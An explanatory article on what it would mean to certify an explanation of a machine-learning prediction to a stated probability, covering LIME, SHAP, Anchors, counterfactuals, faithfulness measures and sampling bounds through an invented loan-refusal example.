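# Certifying that an explanation of a model's prediction can be trusted to a stated probability

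## Explanations of single predictions and why people want them certified

An explanation of a prediction states why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to score loan applications, patients and defendants, and researchers have published dozens of methods for explaining the scores. Most of these methods do not guarantee that the explanation is right. A certificate would provide a guarantee by pairing a claim about the explanation with evidence that someone else can check. The phrase "certificate of explainability" refers to a proposal drawn from several lines of research, not to an established document.

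In an invented example, a lender trains a model on its past loans. The input is one application, made up of twenty facts about the applicant, called features. The output is an estimated chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 25%. One applicant has debts equal to 52% of income and missed a payment seven months ago. The model's estimate is 38%, so the prediction is "refuse". The applicant receives a letter with the explanation "debt-to-income ratio above 45% and a payment missed in the last year", and wants to know whether those two facts really led to the refusal.

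### One refusal, explained three ways

The lender could have explained the same refusal with an attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in the prediction. The two best-known methods for computing attributions are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method first describes the input as components a person can understand, such as "missed a payment: yes or no". It then makes many copies of the input with some of these components switched off and records the model's output for each. Finally, it fits a simple linear formula to the results, using only a few of the components and giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For the refused applicant, they might show that the debt ratio pushed strongly towards refusal, the missed payment pushed less strongly in the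 same direction, and a long spell in the same job pushed slightly towards approval. The formula only has to match the model near this one application, so it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the gap between the model's average output and this particular output as the winnings. Suppose the average estimate over all applicants is 14%. Learning only this applicant's debt ratio raises it to 24%, learning only about the missed payment raises it to 20%, and learning both gives 38%. (Suppose also that the applicant's other facts are so ordinary that learning them changes nothing.) If the debt ratio comes first, it adds 10 points; if it comes second, it adds 18. Its score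 is the average, 14 points. The missed payment adds 14 or 6, so it gets 10, and the two scores together account for the whole gap of 24. In general, with F the set of features and v(S) the expected output when only the features in S are known, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scoring has three properties they want: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing the scores exactly takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have about a million subsets. In practice software approximates, often by assuming that the features are independent, which debt ratios and missed payments plainly are not. The assumption matters because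 "not knowing" a feature has more than one definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that filling in the unknown features from the general population gives different scores from filling them in from people who resemble this applicant, unless the features are independent.

The lender's actual letter gave a rule: if the two conditions hold, the model refuses, whatever the other eighteen facts are. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the team that built LIME, proposed rules of this kind partly because of a weakness the team saw in LIME, which is that users cannot tell which other inputs a set of linear scores applies to. In one of the paper's examples, the word "not" pushes a film review towards "positive" in one sentence and towards "negative" in another, so a reader who applied the first explanation to the second sentence would get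 it backwards. A rule states which inputs it covers. The team required the prediction to stay the same for at least 95% of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and they call this share the rule's precision. On real data from the Lending Club website, one such rule for a model made of 400 decision trees was that a credit score of 649 or lower means a bad loan. In the middle band of credit scores, the rule also had to include the size of the loan.

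A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For the invented applicant, it might read, "had your debt-to-income ratio been 44%, and everything else the same, the lender would have approved the loan". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that this form can help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. It doesn't require explaining the model's internals, which may involve millions of variables. There are usually several counterfactuals to choose from, and the smallest change is not always the most useful, because it may involve something the applicant can't change, such as a missed payment, rather than something they can, such as the size of a debt.

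Neither the rule nor the counterfactual follows from the other. The rule covers only applications that meet both conditions, so it does not apply to someone with a ratio of 44%, whom the model might still refuse on other grounds. Evidence for the rule is therefore not evidence for the advice to get below 45%, and a certificate has to specify which of the two it covers.

### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

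All three forms explain a prediction after it is made. The lender trains the model without considering how to explain it, the model makes its prediction, and a separate procedure then constructs a reason. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this separation as the appeal of the approach, since an organisation can keep its most accurate model and still recover some account of the model's reasoning.

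The alternative is a model that people can read directly. The lender could use a short points table (so many points for a high debt ratio, so many for a missed payment) and refuse anyone above a total. The table would be its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models whenever the stakes are high. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model of three short rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Rudin finds that when data comes in meaningful columns, as in loan applications, choosing a readable model often reduces accuracy only negligibly. The choice is harder for raw text and images because few readable models exist for them.

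Rudin also argues against after-the-fact explanation in general. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

This objection is strong against an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but weaker against one that claims less. The lender's rule covers only applications that meet two conditions, and it can be entirely true of those without describing the rest of the model. The remaining problem is that we may not know whether the rule is true, which a certificate could address.

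Rudin's second complaint is that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without matching what the model does, a problem that a certificate could easily miss. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate one that does not. Fidelity is a numerical measure of how closely an explanation, used as a small model, reproduces the original's outputs. Faithfulness is how far the explanation matches what the model does, and a high fidelity score does not establish it.

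### What goes wrong without a guarantee

Explanations can reveal faults that a model's test accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME then showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

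But that explanation was persuasive because a human could see at once that the words were irrelevant. A debt ratio and a missed payment are just what anyone would expect to see in a refusal, so a wrong explanation naming them would look the same as a right one. The usual methods return an answer for every input, including those where no good answer exists. The LIME paper itself concedes that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. (It suggests estimating the fit and showing that figure to the user, which is a step towards a certificate, though not yet a guarantee.)

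The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. At most one of two conflicting orderings can be the correct answer to the same question about the model. But the methods often measure slightly different things, and a user who sees only a bar chart cannot tell when this is the case.

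*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes that two nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the prediction is the same, so two applicants with almost the same file could get letters giving different reasons. It adds that anyone who appeals by disputing a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that a separate system built by its own logic. The lender can then concede that the explanation is wrong without conceding anything about the refusal.

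Careful testing of a model's predictions does not remove the need to certify its explanations, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Their construction also applies to the lender. Suppose the application form has a box for a type of loan that the lender has not launched yet, so the box is empty in every record used for testing. Take two models that are identical except that one gives the box a heavy weight. The weight has no effect when the box is empty, so the models have the same accuracy, calibration and every other statistic computed from predictions on those records. Once the new loan is on sale, one of the models starts making bad decisions. An inspector who could see how sensitive each model is to each feature would have found the difference at the start.

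The theorem shows that such a pair can exist, not that it is common, although Shakhovska and colleagues note that a deliberately planted trigger has the same structure. They also conclude that an outsider who cannot see inside a model cannot certify it against such failures before deployment. This is true if the outsider only sees predictions on ordinary cases, but one who can submit made-up applications could tick the empty box and see the estimate jump, if they thought to try it.

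### Three senses of "certificate"

People who write about certifying explanations use the word in three ways.

In computer science, a certificate is a short piece of evidence that settles a question. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) defines a certificate for a prediction as a small set of features that, once fixed at their present values, essentially determines the output. An exact certificate guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take, while a looser one allows the output to differ for at most a small share ε of the ways of filling them in. The lender's two conditions would be an exact certificate if no combination of the other eighteen facts could get the application approved. Checking this by brute force is laborious, since even if each of the eighteen were a yes or no there would be 262,144 combinations, and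 every further feature doubles the number. Requiring exactness can also make the explanation useless. Blanc and colleagues note that a single feature may determine the prediction with 1% error when the only exact certificate is the complete list of features.

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) credits *Anchors* with first proposing certificates of this sort as explanations for black-box models, which an outsider can query but not read. In *Proofs as Explanations*, by contrast, the explanation is a handful of known cases that together prove the prediction correct, assuming that some classifier of the chosen type makes no mistakes. This is a claim about the world (the applicant really would default), whereas the lender's rule is a claim about the model. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* uses Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that certain explanation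 algorithms for one class of models are themselves correct.

Certification in the statistical sense allows a known error rate instead of requiring certainty. Somebody tests the explanation on a sample of inputs and reports a bound, along with the chance that the bound is wrong. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) starts with an existing explanation and looks for the largest box around the input within which it keeps a required fidelity, with high probability, using a limited number of queries to the model. The search in *Anchors* also has a guarantee of this type on the precision of the rule it returns, but not on the rule's length. Blanc and colleagues show that the search can return a rule naming a large share of all the features when about two would have been enough.

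In the everyday sense, a certificate is a document that a third party issues, like a safety certificate for a lift. The applicant values it because a body with no stake in the loan has examined the evidence and vouched for the result. Such a document could rest on a proof or a statistical test, but it also needs things that neither provides, such as a named model version, an expiry date and someone to complain to. Official certification schemes deal with these. The senses are easy to confuse. If a lender advertised "certified explanations" based on a sampling test it had run itself, it would have a certificate in the second sense, while its customers would assume the third.

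### Wing's call for verification

The idea comes partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Ten Research Challenge Areas in Data Science*, Jeannette Wing (2020), a computer scientist at Columbia University, listed explanation and formal proof as two separate routes to trust in a model. She wrote that explanation helps a user interpret an outcome, while formal proof establishes "once and for all" that the model has some property. A few weeks later, in *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) set out how formal proof would have to change.

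Traditional verification establishes M ⊨ P, meaning "M satisfies P". M might be a program whose parts run at the same time, and P the property that those parts never block each other permanently. A proof covers every possible run without testing each one. Wing argued that verification must change in two ways for machine-learned models. Their behaviour is probabilistic, so the properties and the reasoning must be too. A model is also meant to work only on certain kinds of data, so the claim must specify which. Wing's formula becomes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including unseen data.

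Wing lists explainability among the properties that a trustworthy system should have, along with accuracy, fairness and several others. However, Wing's examples of what verification might prove are safety, robustness, privacy and fairness, and Wing warns that some properties, including transparency, may be impossible to define formally. In the later version of *Trustworthy AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, Wing nonetheless asks researchers to find what the listed properties have in common and express it in one logical framework. Wing also reports there that participants at a 2019 symposium at Columbia asked for auditing processes that take explainability into account.

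"This model is explainable" may well be too vague to prove, but "The model refuses at least 95% of applications that meet these two conditions" is specific enough. It fits Wing's formula without changes, with M as the lender's model, P as the 95% claim, and D as the population of applications to count over. Wing recognized that D would be the difficult part, because whoever specifies the unseen data must make assumptions about it, quite possibly the same ones used to build the model. Wing suggested checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand. The lender could take D to be last year's applicants, next year's, or every combination of answers the form allows, and the 95% claim might be true of one and false of another.

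## What "trusted with 95% probability" could mean

Suppose the lender added the sentence "This explanation can be trusted with 95% probability" to each refusal. Nobody could test that claim as written. A testable version must specify the property that the explanation is supposed to have, the population of inputs to count over (the reference distribution, D), the level the property must reach (q), the confidence level of the test (1 − α), and the exact version of the model.

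For the lender's rule, the property is that the two conditions are enough for a refusal. Write f for the model, x for the applicant's file, and R for the set of all possible applications that meet both conditions. The claim is then

$$\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z\in R\big]\;\ge\; q .$$

This means the model refuses at least a fraction q of the applications in D that meet both conditions. The left side of the inequality is the rule's precision.

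The model version matters because lenders retrain their models, and a rule that was true of the March model may be false of the April one. Shrinking a model to run on cheaper hardware may also be enough to invalidate the guarantee. In experiments by Shakhovska and colleagues, this compression was among the changes that broke the guarantee on explanations, whereas drift in the data broke the guarantee on predictions.

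### Four numbers that could each be 95%

If "trusted" refers to the rule, then 95% is its precision, meaning that 19 out of 20 matching applicants get the same answer. A rule can reach that precision without being informative. If the model refuses 95% of all applicants, a rule about the number of letters in the applicant's surname would also have a precision of about 95%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes a test that guards against this. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, so the test compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. For the lender's rule, the simplest safeguard is to print the refusal rate for all of D next to the precision.

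The 95% could instead describe the test. A tester who looks at a sample may be unlucky and see only the favourable cases. The confidence level is one minus the highest chance that the test certifies a false claim, and it can be low even when the precision looks high. If a sample contains twenty matching applications and all were refused, the rule's precision in the sample is 100%. But a rule with a true precision just under 95% would produce the same result about 36% of the time, so the confidence that the rule reaches 95% is only about 64%. Conversely, with thousands of applications, a tester might establish with 99.9% confidence that a rule holds for at least 60% of matching applicants, even though 60% is a low precision.

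A lender that sends out 10,000 letters might mean that 95% of them contain an explanation that meets the standard. This is coverage, and it describes the whole batch. The other 500 letters could contain rules with a precision of 70%, and they might go mostly to one group of applicants. An applicant cannot tell whether their letter is one of the 500. Conversely, one applicant's rule could pass a strict test while most of the lender's other letters would fail it.

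Most readers will probably take 95% as a degree of belief, or how sure they should be that the explanation is right. A test alone can't supply that number, because it also depends on how likely the explanation was to be right before the test. Suppose the lender's software proposes 1,000 rules, and only 100 of them have the required precision. The test passes 90% of these good rules and 5% of the bad ones, so it certifies 90 good rules and 45 bad ones. A reader should then be about 67% sure of any certified rule, even though each was correctly certified at a 95% confidence level. If 900 of the rules had been good, a reader could be more than 99% sure of a rule that passed the same test.

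Readers could also confuse all four with the model's confidence in its own prediction. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) examines reasons that logically guarantee a prediction. On several benchmark datasets, the confidence these reasons guaranteed was often much lower than the model's confidence in the case being explained. For the refused applicant, the model's estimate was 38%, but a reason might guarantee only that the estimate stays above the 25% limit.

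### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is, and they want researchers to judge it separately from faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

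They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't understand the model and can only say whether the explanation sounds right. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, are just as sceptical of asking users how much they trust a system. They cite an experiment in which participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. They advise measuring whether an explanation helps people to do a task.

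That is good advice for testing whether an explanation is useful, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and perform better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

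Davis and colleagues also point out that there is generally no "correct" explanation to compare with. A certificate therefore has to rest on a claim that a tester can check against the model itself, not on a match with the right explanation. The lender's rule can be checked this way, since anyone with access to the model can submit matching applications and count the refusals. Jacovi and Goldberg would demand the same checks of a model described as "inherently interpretable", which they treat as a claim that needs verifying. They note that researchers had accepted attention mechanisms (the parts of a language model that weight the words of its input) as built-in explanations before later work cast doubt on them.

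The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a related distinction. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what NIST expects of a system that is meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
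- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. Phillips and colleagues observe that researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation accuracy. The principles set no pass mark, so whoever writes a certificate must choose the property and the level q. D partly serves the same purpose as the knowledge limits, because it specifies which cases the claim covers.

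A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can therefore deserve a certificate. For example, the missed payment on the applicant's file might belong to someone else with the same name. The refusal would be a mistake, but the explanation would still be correct about what led to it, and the applicant could use it to find the error and appeal. If the letter had cited a short employment history instead, it would not deserve a certificate, even if the refusal were right.

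### Faithful in what respect

People who agree that explanations should be faithful can still disagree about whether a given explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight published measures and traces their differences to three choices: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs to compare, and how to combine the results. A measure called sufficiency keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays close to the original. Comprehensiveness removes those features and checks whether the score falls.

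Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. An applicant might have high debts, a missed payment and a recent bankruptcy. The debts and the missed payment may be enough for a refusal, but if the bankruptcy is also enough, removing them would change little. An explanation that names only the debts and the missed payment would then score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third measure, which tests whether an attribution predicts the size of the change in the score.

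They conclude that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open and that the choices should depend on how the explanation will be used. They test this idea on loan refusals in the US, where a lender must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons". These must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the rules don't prescribe a single way to choose the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and listing the factors with the largest shares.

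Shanklin and colleagues show that the factors with the largest Shapley values may not be the most useful ones to correct. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. "These are the principal reasons" is true if it means the factors with the largest shares of the score, but false if it means the factors most useful to correct.

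The choice of reference applicant also matters, so a certificate for an attribution would have to specify it. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the line between approval and refusal, since the notice should show where the application fell short. The lender's rule doesn't need a reference applicant, because it is only a claim of sufficiency.

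### Pass, warning or fail

Researchers have already attached certificates to individual model outputs. In *Explainable AI via Learning to Optimize*, Heaton and Wu Fung (2022) build models that produce each output by solving an optimisation problem. Some parts of the problem encode what experts know, and others come from training data. In a model that reconstructs medical scans, for example, one part requires the image to agree with the scanner's measurements.

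After the model produces its output, a separate step creates the certificates. For each property, software computes a number called the property value, where smaller is better. For agreement with the measurements, this could be the size of the mismatch relative to the measurements. The software then finds the share of training cases whose value was no larger than this one. A share below a chosen cut-off gets the label "pass", larger shares get "warning", and the largest get "fail". The certificate is the property's name and its label, such as "fidelity: pass".

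Heaton and Wu Fung tested this on 2,000 chest images from simulated low-dose CT scans. Each scan gave 5,490 noisy measurements for an image of 16,384 pixels, so the measurements alone could not determine the image. They used no warning label and failed any image whose property value was worse than 95% of the values from training. They compared their model with U-Net (a widely used neural network for images), total variation minimisation (a classical method that favours smooth images) and F-FPN, an earlier network that Heaton had helped to develop.

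| Method | Fail: pixel values in range | Fail: agreement with measurements | Fail: learned image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 5.75% | 96.95% | 3.20% |
| Total variation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.40% |
| F-FPN | 47.15% | 0.40% | 5.05% |
| Heaton and Wu Fung's model | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.70% |

Nearly all of the U-Net's images disagreed with the measurements by more than the cut-off allowed. A doctor looking at the images might not notice this. Heaton and Wu Fung's model never failed this check because its design forces the image to agree with the measurements to within a set tolerance. Its 5.70% failure rate in the last column is close to what we would expect. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of training cases, so about 5% of new images would fail even if they were just like the training ones.

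The 95% here is a percentile, not one of the four probabilities above. The labels show that an output is consistent with the training data and with prior knowledge, and a failed label can help an engineer find the part of the model that needs fixing. They do not certify an explanation, because there is no separate statement of why the model produced this image. Two models that produced the same image for different reasons would get the same labels in the CT test. For the lender, a similar label could show that an estimate of 38% was typical of the training applicants, but not that the debt ratio affected the estimate.

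### Why a short explanation needs a percentage

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation of a whole model cannot always be right if it is much simpler than the model. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a small constant, which allows for the choice of programming language, and yet gives the same output on every input. Then the explanation's program also computes the model, so the model has a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible. The explanation and the model must therefore differ on at least one input. Rudin made the same point informally by saying that a perfect explanation would be the model.

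The explanation may disagree with the model on only one input, which nobody may ever submit. Rao separates the worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any input, from the expected error, which is the average disagreement over D. A much simpler explanation must have a worst-case error above zero, but its expected error can be tiny. Rao argues that the expected error must also be above zero, but this assumes that D gives some weight to every input. An explanation that is wrong only about applications nobody sends in has an expected error of zero. A percentage over D allows for such exceptions and is still an exact claim.

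Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected to all-or-nothing verdicts, because critics can always find a counterexample if the only choices are "faithful" and "not faithful". They asked instead for ways to say "with some degree of confidence" whether the explanation of a specific decision is faithful, which comes close to describing a certificate.

Rao's theorem allows a perfect rule for part of a model, and the lender's rule might have no exceptions, but exact rules tend to be long. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan approval whose exact reason might need six conditions, including citizenship and time in employment. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can reason about only four or five interacting facts at once. A reason with just two conditions, on income and debt ratio, would be far easier to use, but in their example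 2% of the applicants who match it get a different decision. They call this 2% the relevance error, and the remaining 98% is the precision.

Any such figure depends on D. Koriche and colleagues generate altered inputs from a family of distributions with an adjustable setting, σ, in which the probability of an input z falls with the number of features on which it differs from x:

$$D(z)\propto e^{-\sigma\cdot(\text{number of features changed})}.$$

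If the lender's other eighteen facts were each a yes or a no, the altered applications would differ from the real one on an average of nine of them at σ = 0 and fewer than one at σ = 3. A rule could easily hold for 99% of the near-copies at σ = 3, which mostly share the applicant's modest savings and ordinary job, but for only 70% of the more varied set at σ = 0. The lender could avoid choosing σ by using real past applications, and that would be easier to justify to an applicant. But real applications would never test the box for a type of loan not yet on sale, because they all leave it empty.

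### A specimen certificate

The lender could fill in the blanks for the refused applicant as follows. The entries are invented, and 95% is both the precision and the confidence level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Refuse (estimated chance of default 38%; limit 25%) |
| Explanation | "Debt-to-income ratio above 45% and a payment missed in the last year" |
| Property claimed | The two conditions are enough for a refusal: of the applications in D that meet both, the model refuses at least a share q |
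| Model version | Default model 4.2 with a 25% limit; retraining, compressing the model or moving the limit creates a new version |
| Reference distribution, D | All complete applications received from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, each equally likely |
| Required precision, q | 95% (for comparison, the model refuses 18% of all applications in D) |
| Confidence level, 1 − α | 95%: if the rule's precision were below q, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of passing it |
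| Evidence | The sampled applications, the model's answers and the test procedure, in a form that another tester can rerun |
| Not claimed | That the applicant would have defaulted; that a ratio below 45% would have led to approval; that other applicants' letters meet the same standard; that the reader should be 95% sure of the explanation |

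## Testing a stated reason by sampling

The specimen certificate claims that the lender's model refuses at least 95% of the applications in D that meet both conditions. A tester can check this with black-box access, by querying the model without seeing inside it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the rule, D, the required precision q and the confidence level before seeing any results.
2. Draw applications from D that meet both conditions, and let the other eighteen facts fall as they do in D.
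3. Submit each application to the model and count the refusals.
4. Compute a lower bound on the rule's precision from the count, by a method whose bound is higher than the true precision in at most 5% of tests.
5. Certify the rule only if the lower bound exceeds q.

A tester who has every application in D can run all the matching ones through the model and report the exact precision. Testers sample when this is impractical, perhaps because the lender limits the number of queries or because D is a procedure for generating new applications rather than a list of old ones.

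### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 matching applications and the model refuses 978 of them. The precision in the sample is 97.8%, but the true precision could be somewhat lower. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the precision L at which a result this good would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=978}^{1000}\binom{1000}{i}L^{i}(1-L)^{1000-i}=0.05 .$$

The solution is about 0.969. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that needs only a pocket calculator:

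$$0.978-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.978-0.039=0.939 .$$

A claim of 96% precision, like the 95% on the specimen certificate, therefore passes under Clopper–Pearson and fails under Hoeffding. Both bounds are valid. Hoeffding's holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, and its margin is the same whether the sample precision is 50% or 98%. Clopper–Pearson uses the fact that each answer is yes or no, and its margin is smaller when nearly all the answers agree, because the sample precision then varies less by chance. To certify 95% from 1,000 applications, Hoeffding requires 989 refusals and Clopper–Pearson 962. A tester counting refusals has little reason to use Hoeffding, but the certificate should name the method so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

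The arithmetic is simplest when the tester allows no exceptions. A rule with precision q gets through n draws without an exception with probability qⁿ, so the tester needs n large enough for qⁿ to fall to 5% or less. This takes 59 draws for a precision of 95% and 299 for 99%. Allowing an exception or two requires more draws:

| Exceptions allowed | Draws needed for 95% precision | Draws needed for 99% precision |
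|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

(The confidence level is 95% throughout.)

Small tests need few draws, but they reject many good rules, so failing one is weak evidence against a rule. A rule with a true precision of 97.8% would pass a test of 59 draws with no exceptions allowed only about 27% of the time. It would pass a test of 1,000 draws with 38 exceptions allowed more than 99.9% of the time.

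The count also does not reflect how close each decision was. A refusal at an estimated default chance of 25.1% counts the same as one at 90%. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) object to precision for this reason and prefer the model's average output over the matching inputs. The average also gives a lower bound on the precision. Suppose the estimates for matching applications average 45% and never exceed 60%. Estimates are at most 60% for refused applications and at most 25% for approved ones, so a precision of P allows an average of at most 60P + 25(1 − P), and P must be at least 20/35, or 57%. This bound is far too loose to certify 95%, but a tester could report the average next to the precision without running more queries.

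### How Anchors finds a rule

So far the tester has started with a rule that someone else supplied. The *Anchors* method has to find the rule as well. Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule A that fits the input being explained and satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where they set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. These correspond to q and α. The precision of a given rule is a fixed number, so the probability here comes from the luck of the sampling. Among the rules that qualify, the method prefers the one that applies to the largest share of D. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps the same condition.

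The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. For the refused applicant, the first round would compare twenty rules of one condition each. Sampling all twenty equally would waste queries on weak candidates, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, each query to the model is a play, and a play wins if the model gives the same answer as it did for the original input.

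An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which candidates to sample. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of each one. At each turn it samples once from the candidate with the best average so far and once from whichever of the others has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower bound. The full method keeps the ten best candidates in each round instead of one, so a poor early choice does not ruin the search.

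A candidate qualifies as an anchor once its lower bound is above 95%, and the method rejects it once its upper bound is below 95%. If 95% lies between the two bounds, the method keeps sampling until one of them crosses 95%. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every fact about the applicant is trivially correct. For predictions close to the model's dividing line, the anchor may be nearly that long. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gives a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for this prediction needs nine conditions. Two anchors can also conflict, because an applicant might match both the rule for one person's refusal and the rule for another person's approval.

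Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model. Their earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), had distinguished how often people think they can predict a model from how often they are right. *Anchors* measured both in 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw some predictions and an explanation, then predicted the model's answers for new cases or said "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 54.8% with no explanation. They took 13 seconds per case with an anchor and 28.5 seconds with LIME.

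Readers shown anchors also answered far fewer cases than those shown LIME explanations, 43.1% against 89.2%. Much of the benefit seems to come from readers knowing when the rule does not apply. After a second explanation, the LIME group was slightly more accurate on the income data (89.9% to 87.4%), while the anchor group was much more accurate on data about reoffending (95.8% to 72.9%). The participants were a few students with relevant training, so the study is modest evidence about how a refused applicant would read such a rule.

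### Why a search needs a second test

Searching through many rules can invalidate the test's guarantee. Suppose the lender's software proposes 200 rules for the same refusal, each with a true precision just below 95%, and tests each one on its own sample at a 95% confidence level. Each rule has about a 5% chance of passing, so about ten will be falsely certified. If the lender prints the rule with the best score and reports 95% confidence, that figure applies only to a single test, while the whole search was almost certain to certify at least one rule falsely.

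The simplest remedy is to have the software search one set of applications, choose one rule, and then test that rule on a fresh sample that played no part in the search. The chance of certifying a false claim is then back to 5%, however many rules the software discarded. But the lender gets only one attempt. If it responds to a failure by submitting its second-best rule, then its third-best, it is searching again. After fourteen attempts with rules that just miss the standard, the chance that at least one has passed is above 50%.

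Alternatively, the tester can make each test stricter by dividing α by the number of rules. With 200 rules, each has to pass at 0.025% instead of 5%, which raises the number of draws without an exception from 59 to 162. The draws needed per rule grow slowly with the number of rules. If each of the twenty facts can appear in a rule only at the applicant's own value, there are 6,195 possible rules with up to four conditions, and correcting for all of them takes 229 draws per rule. But testing 200 rules at 162 draws each takes 32,400 queries in total, whereas a fresh test of one chosen rule could need only 59. The correction also has to count every rule the search could have returned, and a lender has an incentive to leave some out.

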